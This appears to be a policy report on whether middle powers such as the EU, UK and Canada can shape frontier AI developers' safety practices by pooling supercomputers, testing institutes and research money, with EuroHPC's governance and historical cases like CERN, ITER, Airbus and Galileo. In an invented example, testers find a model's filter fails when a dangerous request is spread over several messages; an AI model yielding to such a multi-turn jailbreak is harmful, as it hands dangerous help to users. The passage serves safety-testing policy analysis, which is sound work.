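# Whether middle powers can shape frontier AI safety by pooling research infrastructure

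## Who are the middle powers, and what would count as leverage over a frontier developer?

A middle power in artificial intelligence (AI) is a state or bloc that has substantial wealth, talent or industry but hosts no leading-edge AI company. The United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are the usual examples. Their people and firms rely on models from a few companies in the United States and China, and they share the danger if one of those models helps someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Governments and researchers have proposed that these states pool supercomputers, laboratories, research money and testing institutes, partly to influence how the companies handle safety. In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said her country would work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and others to help shape a technology that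 the United States and China dominate, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. A general-purpose model can take on a wide range of tasks, from translation to programming, but may be well behind the frontier. Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A developer's home government is the one with legal authority over it, which for these three is the US government. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recounts how Washington used that authority in June 2026 to order Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its strongest models, an order it later lifted.

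The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and the fifty top-ranked models all come from them, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security. Almost every other state uses frontier models through cloud services and APIs, which the supplier can shut off.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and use them to run the model. A closed model stays on the developer's own machines, so the company can repair a safeguard the day after an outsider finds a hole in it. With an open-weight model, people already have copies and can train the safeguards away, as *Sovereign by necessity?* notes. Anyone who wants to influence the safety of an open-weight model therefore has to do it before release.

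### Where the line falls

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and so must govern models made elsewhere, by companies "it cannot license or tax". A jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a California statute, Senate Bill 53, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The definition deliberately leaves out wealth. A definition based on economic advancement would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding obligations on developers in the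 sample.

The Astralis Foundation, which is offering about $10 million for work on middle powers and AI, starts with what a state can bargain with. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* names the UK, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, though it says the list is not fixed. The bargaining assets it describes are positions in the supply chains for chips and robots, capital and markets, diplomatic weight, and capable officials and researchers.

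The Astralis list omits half of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping study: Brazil, Chile, India, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The foundation's emphasis on assets is more useful for a question about pooling, because pooling depends on what each state can contribute. But its list fits that criterion poorly, since it leaves out Taiwan, home to the world's largest contract chipmaker. It seems better to keep both conditions, the absence of a frontier developer and substantial assets, and to judge each state against them. Taiwan, India and the Emirates then qualify, and Peru probably does not.

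France and Canada are borderline cases. Each hosts a company that trains general-purpose models, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Schwab and colleagues count both countries as middle powers because neither company's estimated compute reaches 10²⁶ operations. That reason has weakened because rules that count operations often miss the ways developers now improve their models. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, the first stage of training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages, and from techniques such as distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

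In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone can miss capable models, and said the company had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If Claude can reach the frontier below 10²⁶, Mistral's position below it is weak evidence that France is a middle power. Capability is better evidence, and the absence of French models from the top fifty is enough to classify France as a middle power for now.

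### What an outsider might want to change

A developer makes several choices that affect safety, and an outsider could try to influence any of them. The earliest is how to test a model before release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Capability testers might check whether the model can find an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. Uplift testing compares what people achieve with and without the model, which comes closest to measuring added danger. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions in their sample that included uplift testing, and most of the instruments that called for some test did not specify what result would count as failure. An outsider could ask for more tests, for testers the developer does not employ, or for a result that would stop a release.

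Developers also guard against misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and checking suspicious accounts. Securing the weights matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters, and the company cannot recall the copy. Incident reporting is how people outside the company learn that something has gone wrong. The law requires little here too, and none of the instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined imposes a binding duty to report a near miss.

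Companies have the most to lose from a request to delay a release, because a rival may use the time to gain ground. Developers have begun to discuss delays among themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on their models and hold off crossing each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed shared measures but listed drawbacks of the one Pachocki favoured (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). At least two developers were therefore already considering the idea, which makes it harder to credit a government with any later delay.

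### Four strategies, and three things to pool

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, sets out four courses for middle powers. The first is to specialise by dominating one stage of the supply chain that others cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands bargaining power. Specialising takes heavy investment and a good guess about which stage will matter in ten years. A country can also lose what it has built. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for a little over $500 million, as a major strategic loss.

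A state can instead align with one superpower. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence and received privileged access to American models and a place in the Stargate data-centre programme. This leaves it exposed to changes in American policy. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* defines middle powers as advanced economies that are still keeping their options open, so the Emirates may no longer be one now that it has chosen a side. Hedging avoids that commitment. Japan buys American chips and cloud services but also funds its own Japanese-language models, which preserves some ability to switch suppliers. Hedging requires skilled buyers and constant attention, and it can make all sides suspicious.

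The remaining option is pooling, which Chatham House calls sharing. States invest together, align their rules and bargain as a group. The EU is the most developed example, with joint supercomputers, joint research programmes and a common AI law. Chatham House expects sharing to work best where states face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline on members. It sees the main benefit as defensive, because a superpower finds it harder to isolate or coerce one member of a group. It does not expect the EU to lead at the frontier.

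All four strategies aim at what Chatham House calls sovereignty, a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. The safety practices of foreign developers are a side issue. For example, the advice on sharing recommends joint funds for computing, common purchasing standards and research consortia, but not joint testing of other countries' models. The advice on alignment does say that a junior partner should maintain the capacity to evaluate foreign systems, in case the terms of the partnership get worse.

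Much of the debate over "leverage" is about access and dependence. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should make its continued access to AI serve the interests of both Washington and the developers. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra attacks the European version of this argument, saying that closer integration with American laboratories would lead to further capture. But even if a state could win everything British Progress hopes for, the developer might not change how it tests its models.

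Each resource that states can pool would influence a developer in a different way. States can use shared computers to train their own models or run safety experiments, but teams must divide the available computing time. Laboratories and research money produce findings that any number of developers can use without depriving one another, provided they want to. Testing capacity, meaning specialist staff, test sets and secure facilities, affects a developer's practices most directly. It also depends most on the developer, since a thorough test before release requires a model that only the company can provide.

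### A test for leverage

Leverage over a frontier developer is the ability to get it to change a safety practice it would otherwise have kept. Membership, meetings and statements that change no developer's practice are symbolic participation. Three questions help to tell them apart in a given case:

1. Did a developer change a named practice?
2. Would it have made the change without the pooled resource?
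3. Would the influence survive a refusal by the developer or by its home government?

The word "named" excludes vague claims of influence. A postponed launch or a rebuilt filter counts, but a signature on a declaration counts only if it leads to action.

It is harder to establish whether the change would have happened without the pooled resource, because nobody can observe that alternative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, where they would verify safety practices and report incidents. If a group of governments had asked for this, they would need evidence that their request influenced Anthropic, which had its own reasons to want outside confirmation. A dated record of a flaw that testers reported and the company then fixed would be good evidence,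 as would a comparison with a rival that had no contact with the testers and left the same flaw unfixed. To credit the pooling, the governments would also have to show that one country's institute could not have done the work alone.

Refusal can take two forms. A developer may stop cooperating because it decides that outside testing takes too much time, or it may be willing to cooperate but be forbidden by its home government to share a model with foreigners. An arrangement might survive one kind of refusal but not the other.

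An invented case shows how the answers can vary. Five middle powers have set up a joint testing institute, and an American developer, Larkfield, is about to release a new model.

At the lowest level, the five have presence. Larkfield's head of policy attends the institute's annual meeting and signs a statement on responsible release, but Larkfield still releases its model on the date it had already planned. Presence may lead to something later, though so far it fails the first question.

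Information is more useful. The institute buys ordinary customer access after the release and discovers that the model can write working attacks on the control systems of water utilities. It warns the utilities in its five member states, and they fix the vulnerabilities. This makes the public in those countries safer, but it is not leverage, because Larkfield changes nothing. Some sceptics think middle powers should put most of their effort into this kind of work. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, holds that the tractable work is governing how AI is deployed, and that attempts to constrain frontier development from outside are now counterproductive.

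Under influence by consent, Larkfield lends the institute a copy of its model before release. The testers find that the model's filter fails if a user spreads a dangerous request over several messages. Larkfield, which had missed this flaw, rebuilds the filter and launches two weeks late. This passes the first question and, if no national institute would have found the flaw, the second. The following year, a new chief executive declines to share the next model, and the institute cannot compel access. Most real testing bodies are in this position. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the mapping study with an evaluation body, Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU has a body that can act on its findings.

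The five states could instead impose a condition by passing a law that closes their markets to any frontier model the institute has not tested. Larkfield would rather skip the test, but it earns a fifth of its revenue in those markets, so it would submit the model and fix the problems the testers find. If Washington then forbade Larkfield to give models to foreign testers, the company would have to leave the five markets unless one side gave way. The outcome would depend on whether the five states could do without the model for longer than Larkfield and Washington could do without the revenue.

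## What has Europe's shared supercomputing programme built, and who decides how it is used?

The EU has pooled supercomputers since 2018 through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, a public body in Luxembourg. By July 2026 it had deployed twelve machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). It aims to give European researchers, companies and public bodies more computing power and to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers. Any influence over American AI developers would be a by-product, but EuroHPC is a good place to look for it because few groups of states have pooled hardware on this scale.

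### Members, money and votes

The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC lists as members the EU (represented by the European Commission), all 27 EU states, Iceland and Norway. Switzerland, Turkey, Montenegro and North Macedonia could join if they took part in one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC. The UK joined in 2024. Two industry associations are also members but have no votes.

The EU originally promised up to €3.08 billion, on condition that the participating states at least matched it. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the ceiling to €4.12 billion and added rules for a larger kind of site, the AI gigafactory. The EU's share of the cost depends on the type of facility:

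| Facility | Most the EU pays | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | 50% of purchase and running costs | The host state, or a group of states |
| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% of purchase and running costs | The host state, or a group of states |
| Industrial supercomputer | 35% of the purchase cost | A group of companies |
| AI gigafactory | 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment | States pay at least as much as the EU, and the consortium that builds the site pays the remainder |

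Computing time on EuroHPC supercomputers is divided according to who paid for them. If the EU pays half the cost of a high-end machine, EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time, and the states that paid the other half allocate the rest as they like. Finland, for example, shares the national half of its LUMI supercomputer with ten other countries that helped pay for it. EuroHPC therefore controls at most half of the time on any machine, and usually less on a smaller one.

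EuroHPC's governing board has one representative from the Commission and one from each participating state. The Commission casts half of all the votes as a block. How the states divide the other half depends on the decision:

- To set the rules for using the EU's share of machine time, every state has an equal vote. A proposal needs the Commission and at least half of the states.
- To decide which machines to buy and who will host them, only EU states vote alongside the Commission. A proposal needs the Commission and 55 per cent of those states, with 65 per cent of their combined population.
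- To approve the purchase of a particular machine, the states vote in proportion to what they are paying for it, and a proposal needs 75 per cent of all votes. If one state pays the whole national share, it and the Commission can each block the other.

The 2026 amendment also adjusted the states' voting rights for gigafactories, according to a note from the Council of the European Union.

The Commission can veto any of these decisions but cannot make any of them alone. A rule requiring every user of the EU's computing hours to follow a safety practice would need approval from the Commission and half of the states, and it would not apply to anyone using a host country's hours.

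### How a research group gets machine time

Suppose a university group in Helsinki wants to measure how much retraining it takes to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. It can apply to Finland for some of the country's computing time on LUMI, or to EuroHPC for some of the EU's share on any of the machines.

A university group in a member state can apply to EuroHPC for computing time through one of its continuously open calls. Groups in countries associated with the EU's research or digital programmes are also eligible, and the board can admit applicants from elsewhere if that serves the EU's interests. Other scientists review the proposal under a procedure set by the board. If it succeeds, the university pays nothing. The computing centre that hosts the machine provides the hours, records them and reports their use to the board every January. The group must share what it learns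 under open-science rules, but small companies working on their own innovations are exempt.

Companies can also buy hours for ordinary commercial work at market prices, but this work may take up no more than a fifth of the EU's share. The board can write separate rules for projects it considers strategic. The examples in the 2021 regulation are large scientific programmes, such as Destination Earth, which simulates the planet, and the Human Brain Project. The machines are mainly for civilian use, but the EU can order immediate access for an emergency or for its security and defence.

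### What the machines have produced

JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is the largest of the machines, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips suitable for training AI. Leonardo, in Bologna, has nearly 14,000 from an older Nvidia generation, and MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, has about 4,500. LUMI has about 12,000 chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

European teams have used the shared supercomputers to train mostly small models that serve European languages. LUMI was used to train Poro, a Finnish and English model with 34 billion parameters. A European consortium trained EuroLLM, which covers all the EU's official languages, on MareNostrum 5, and Italian researchers trained Minerva on Leonardo. Mistral AI thanked Leonardo's operators for their help when it released its first model in 2023. These models are useful, especially for languages that matter little to American companies, but none was at the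 frontier. The Council of the European Union expects even the most advanced sites in the current network to be capable of developing "mainly middle-range AI models".

EuroHPC spreads its supercomputers across its member countries. A country that hosts a high-end or mid-range machine must wait at least five years before it can compete to host another of the next generation. This is fair to smaller members, but it makes it harder to build one very large site. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors criticised a similar lack of concentration in European AI policy in general, finding that the Commission and national governments were not coordinating their AI measures effectively. This is only indirect evidence about EuroHPC.

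The 2026 amendment is meant to connect existing supercomputers. A government that has built a national machine at least as powerful as an established EuroHPC supercomputer can ask for an official seal, and EuroHPC then links the machine to its network. The government may lend some of the machine's computing time, which EuroHPC allocates as if it were the EU's own. But the loan does not count towards the country's required contribution to EuroHPC, so a government whose own researchers are waiting for time has little reason to offer much.

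### AI Factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC has also set up nineteen AI Factories in sixteen countries, each combining a supercomputer with specialists who help start-ups and researchers use it. Thirteen smaller "Antennas" extend this support to other places. EuroHPC JU puts the investment in AI Factories at €2.6 billion.

Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI Factory, and must be able to handle very large models from development to everyday use. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven. Four would have at least 75,000 chips each and three would have at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, all seven would have at least 600,000 chips, about twenty-five times as many as JUPITER.

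Eighteen EU states signed up to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The plan is for up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. It is part of InvestAI, which the Commission announced in February 2025 to raise money for European AI.

Much of the public money is not yet certain. The EU would spend up to €500 million on each of four projects and up to €1 billion on each of the other three, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. Matching contributions from the states would double the EU's €5 billion maximum to €10 billion. But the EU has committed only €1 billion from its current budget. The other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that the EU has yet to adopt, according to Open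 Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

The EU will also have a weaker position in the gigafactories than in its supercomputers. The 2026 regulation allowed it either to help pay for the equipment or to promise to buy computing time later, and the tender uses the second option. Private consortia will raise the money, build the sites and run them. If the EU bought time worth 17 per cent of the computing equipment at a site with 100,000 chips, and the states together bought the same amount, they would control the equivalent of 34,000 chips. That is more than JUPITER has, but the consortium could still sell time on the other 66,000.

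It could sell much of that capacity to American companies. The tender allows global cloud providers to be "anchor customers", whose large early contracts make a site financially viable. The services they run there may fall outside the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. Open Future sees this as contradictory because the likely customers include the companies whose dominance the gigafactories are supposed to reduce.

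### Where the tender stands

The timetable has slipped several times. EuroHPC JU once planned to open bidding in "February 2026 or later". It opened bidding in July with a deadline of 12 November, which it then moved to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the postponement came after no bids had arrived. The lack of bids may mean little, since the report appeared three weeks before the original deadline and bidders for projects of this size have no reason to submit early.

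On 5 November EuroHPC again extended the deadline for Lot 1, one of the tender's two parts, to 4 February 2027. The extension gives member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for Lot 2 remained 3 December. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start operating within 18 months.

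Some companies still want to bid. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan a joint bid for a single gigafactory spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. EU law permits this if one consortium runs all the sites as an integrated system and at least one site is big enough to be a gigafactory by itself. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace also wants to bid, although its project manager complained that another unexpected delay did not look very professional, according to Sedlák in *Sliby vs. realita*.

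Deutsche Telekom is more doubtful, for financial reasons. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that he had expected guaranteed public demand for 30 to 35 per cent of a gigafactory's capacity, but that the terms would yield 10 to 15 per cent at most. Operators would also have to keep 60 per cent of capacity available for the public sector, which could leave expensive chips idle. Höttges said Telekom's investors could not finance that at present, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. Telekom's own AI data centre in Munich, where a German language model called Soofi is being trained, has sold out, and the company is doubling the number of chips there. The problem seems to be the terms of the tender more than a lack of European demand.

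### Apertus, a looser kind of pooling

Switzerland has pooled research infrastructure on a smaller scale. In September 2025, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a family of open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and published the code and details of the training data along with the weights.

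One country therefore paid for the expensive part, and the sharing began after the release. Public AI, a non-profit project, has offered Apertus to the public on computers donated by partners in several countries. This arrangement needs no treaty, voting rules or common budget, and the other partners can keep running the model if one leaves. However, the partners have no common say in how the Swiss team trains or tests the next version. The model's openness is valuable for safety research because outsiders can trace its behaviour back to its training data, which closed models rarely allow, but it gives nobody leverage over the companies that make closed models.

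### Does the hardware give Europe leverage?

No frontier developer is known to have changed a safety practice because of EuroHPC, so the programme fails the first question in the test of leverage. Its rules make such a change unlikely. The articles on access in the 2021 regulation and on gigafactories in the 2026 amendment cover who may use the machines, for what purposes and at what price, but they do not require users to test models for dangerous capabilities or report incidents.

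Safety appears among the programme's general aims. The 2024 amendment that created the AI Factories has "trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its title, and in April 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) invited proposals to improve coordination among the factories, partly to promote "trustworthiness and compliance". The board will also consider security and trustworthiness when it compares gigafactory bids. Individual calls for applications can set further terms, and the EU's AI Act applies to developers whichever computers they use. But these measures are all aimed at people who build or use European facilities.

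A stricter condition would have the same limitation. If the Commission and half of the states agreed, EuroHPC could refuse machine time to any team that did not have its model tested before release. A European start-up that depended on free machine time would probably comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would lose nothing by refusing, because they do not depend on EuroHPC's machines to train their models. Mistral is the closest to an exception, but it is not a frontier developer.

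The rules do not set aside time for AI safety researchers either. In the gigafactories, the board must reserve some capacity for EU-funded research projects, so a safety group with an EU grant could benefit. The 2026 amendment also allows free computing time for teams that win a competition to develop "open-frontier" models, which they must make widely available. It does not require a safety test in return, even though nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The board could declare safety research strategic and give it a fixed share of hours without a new law. This would produce more knowledge about making models safe, but developers could still ignore it.

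Defenders of the programme can reply that Europe needs capacity before it can have influence. The Council of the European Union argues that regions able to develop and use frontier models at scale will lead innovation and attract the best people. By the same reasoning, engineers who have trained large models are better judges of a developer's safety claims. That is true, but it is a weak argument for gigafactories, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. Defenders can also argue that a government with a European alternative could more easily refuse an unsafe American product. That would matter more, but it requires European models that customers would accept as substitutes, and EuroHPC has not yet produced any.

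Critics add that the hardware makes Europe dependent on the United States. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that the chips will still be American. According to european.cloud (2026), the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help secure supplies. All three are American companies whose exports the US government can restrict. EuroHPC's mission calls for a European supply chain only "as far as possible". EuroHPC may negotiate joint chip contracts for all the gigafactories, which could get them better prices and delivery dates but would not give them another source of chips if the US government stopped the sales.

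American companies could become somewhat dependent on Europe if they rented a large part of the gigafactories. Each site will have a public body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund it, which must approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that might raise concerns about the EU's security or autonomy. In principle, this body could demand safety commitments in return for approval. But a large American customer could probably rent capacity elsewhere, while the gigafactory might not cover its costs without that customer.

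## What do CERN, ITER, Airbus and Galileo show about pooling?

European states pooled money and expertise long before EuroHPC, often in fields where the United States was ahead. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs the world's most powerful collider. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners, including the United States, are building in southern France. Airbus makes airliners that compete with Boeing's, and Galileo is Europe's alternative to the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Proposals for joint AI projects often borrow these names. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* proposes a "CERN for AI", and Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* recommends an "Airbus for AI".

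### CERN

CERN's members pay into a common budget to buy machines that none of them could easily afford alone. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases each state's contribution on its average national income over the latest three years with available figures. The members revise the contribution scale every three years. They can limit any one state's share of a programme and charge poorer members less. A country that joins late must pay towards equipment the others have already bought.

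Each state has one vote on CERN's Council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs the approval of two-thirds of the states voting, and all member states must agree to admit a new one. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. The Council appoints a director-general to run the laboratory, and neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government. EuroHPC is much less centralised, since the states that help pay for its machines control at least half of the computing time.

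CERN's founders needed nearly five years to agree on these rules and ratify them. In 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory in a message to a conference in Lausanne (reprinted in Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*). The American physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea to UNESCO in 1950, and the convention came into force in September 1954. Seifert's blog post on the negotiations gives most of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who toured Europe to win over governments. Niels Bohr doubted that research on this scale was feasible, and the British wondered whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

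Seifert also thinks that the US government backed CERN for strategic reasons. It wanted to bring West Germany back into European science, and it expected a laboratory without reactors to occupy physicists who might otherwise work on nuclear weapons. Seifert calls this account a patchwork of inferences, so it is only a plausible reading. If it is right, CERN got started partly because it suited the United States, a stronger power outside the project.

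CERN had a clearer effect on the United States four decades later. In 1993 the House of Representatives voted almost two to one against further money for the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator in Texas, and Congress cancelled it. The collider's rising cost was a major reason, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Outlook on LHC Agreement* (1997). CERN was planning its own accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a tunnel it already had.

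In December 1997 the United States agreed to provide $531 million in goods and services for the LHC, about 10 per cent of the cost of the collider and its detectors. It had never before contributed significantly to building an accelerator abroad, according to AIP's *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement* (1997). Congress nearly blocked the deal. Joe Barton, whose Texas district contained the abandoned Superconducting Super Collider tunnel, urged colleagues to "walk away" from any agreement with CERN, AIP reported. Negotiators then revised the deal to guarantee American scientists a role in the research, according to *Revised LHC deal quiets congress*. The agreement also capped the American contribution and made CERN responsible for any overruns.

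The United States joined CERN as an observer, without a vote. It completed its contribution on budget and ahead of schedule, and SSTI, an American group that promotes innovation policy, expected Americans to be the largest national group at the collider. CERN had attracted money and people from a richer country. But Congress had created the opportunity by cancelling the American collider, and CERN could have done nothing if Congress had also refused to fund the European one. The Americans also didn't have to give up any practice they wanted to keep.

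### ITER

ITER's members mainly pool components. Europe pays almost half of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally, according to ITER (2026). They deliver about 90 per cent of their contributions as parts and buildings instead of cash. Because prices differ between countries and change over time, the project values each part in the ITER Unit of Account, its own accounting currency.

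Governments like this system because it gives their own manufacturers work and experience. The US law that authorised membership of ITER required the country's share of high-technology components to be at least proportionate to its financial contribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025). The law also barred the US from paying for cost overruns on other members' components.

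ITER's members split even single systems between countries so that each gets a share of the interesting work. The United States and Japan collaborate on the central magnet. China, Europe, South Korea, Russia and the United States make parts of the "blanket" that lines the reactor, and six of the seven members help produce the magnets, according to ITER. Each member's own agency signs the contracts with manufacturers. The central organisation has to make the pieces fit together but does not control most of the money.

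This arrangement has not gone well for ITER. The partners originally expected to finish construction in 2016 and start experiments in 2020, at a total cost of $10 billion. After revisions in 2016 and 2024, they expect full operation in 2039 at a cost of about $20 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The European Court of Auditors estimates that Europe's contribution alone will cost €25.8 billion. The two estimates must be counting different things, which shows how hard it is to price a machine when each partner buys its own parts. The 2024 plan also moves the end of the project from 2042 to 2059, although the international agreement behind it expires in 2042 unless the members extend it.

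It is less clear how much of the delay comes from sharing work by nationality. *ITER Fusion Project Struggles To Put the Pieces Together*, a 2012 Slashdot post by ananyo, reported warnings from people familiar with the project that its complex purchasing system could cause further delays. ITER blames the pandemic, the difficulty of making components for the first time, and faults in parts of the reactor vessel and its cooling pipes. Some of these problems would have arisen under any system. But splitting the work means that one late or faulty part can hold up everyone, and no single manager can easily move the order to a better supplier. After Russia invaded Ukraine, one large magnet spent months in St Petersburg waiting for a ship, although Science|Business reported that this would not delay the project as a whole. Russia still had a role in ITER in September 2026, according to Euronews'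 *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026).

Recent progress suggests that better management can make up for some of this. In *ITER*, the director-general, Barabaschi (2026), listed a major reorganisation, new assembly contracts and tighter control of the design among the reforms since 2023, and reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget. By July 2026 workers had installed the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections, almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). However, the work is early only against the 2024 plan, which had already added about a decade to the schedule.

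ITER is a poor test of whether pooling gives members influence over a stronger outsider, because the strongest states are members. The closest thing to an outsider is the private fusion industry. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 45 companies, 25 of them American, and reports some researchers think these companies may reach key milestones before ITER does. ITER shares technical knowledge with private companies, but they can use it without accepting any obligation.

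### Airbus

Taylor and Tan note that in the 1970s European governments pooled capital and talent and coordinated their industrial policies to create a manufacturer that could compete with Boeing. French and German companies founded Airbus in 1970, and Spanish and British partners joined later. Governments lent it much of the money to develop new aircraft, which it was to repay as the aircraft sold. The national partners ran Airbus together until 2001, when they turned it into a single company.

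Airbus also divided its work between countries, which sometimes caused trouble. In 2006 it had to delay the A380, its largest airliner, because engineers in Germany and France had used different versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit. Airbus had strong reasons to fix the problem because airlines could complain, demand compensation or buy from Boeing. ITER has no customers to put it under similar pressure.

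Airbus did not overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003. Its influence on Boeing is easiest to see in Boeing's response to the A320neo, a version of Airbus's most popular airliner with more efficient engines. Airbus announced the A320neo in 2010, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

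Boeing changed its plans because of competition from Airbus, which European governments had helped to create, but the change did not make flying safer. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and try to avoid delays. This is an awkward precedent for the hope that a publicly funded competitor would make AI companies more careful. Europe's shared aviation regulator can ground Boeing's aircraft, but that power comes from law and does not depend on having a European manufacturer.

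### Galileo

The EU and the European Space Agency pooled money to build Galileo, a network of about 30 satellites, to stop depending on GPS, which the US military controls. EU governments authorised negotiations with the US in September 1999, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2011), and the two sides signed a treaty in June 2004.

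Galileo may have influenced American policy before any of its satellites were launched. Until May 2000, the US government deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less precise. *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004) attributes the decision to stop partly to commercial users and partly to the threat of Galileo. But President Clinton had already promised in 1996 to end the practice within ten years, so Galileo at most brought the change forward.

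The main dispute was over radio frequencies, because Galileo's planned signals overlapped with M-code, a new American military signal. In a war, American forces might want to jam Galileo to stop an enemy from using it, but doing so would also jam M-code. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to ask European defence ministries to raise the problem with the civilian ministers in charge of Galileo. Lewis thinks this was a miscalculation, because most European defence ministries had little say in civilian programmes.

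American officials first argued that an improved GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, then that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS. In 2003 they accepted that they could not stop Galileo, and the negotiations turned to making the two systems compatible.

Late in 2003 Europe gave the US military what it most wanted by agreeing to change Galileo's encrypted government signal so that it would not disrupt M-code, the American military signal, SpaceDaily reported. The annex to the *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of GALILEO and GPS* (2004) describes signals that all centre on the same frequency but put most of their power at different distances on either side of it: about 1 megahertz for the shared civilian signal, 10 for M-code and 15 for the European government signal. This separation makes it easier for American forces to jam the other signals without losing their own.

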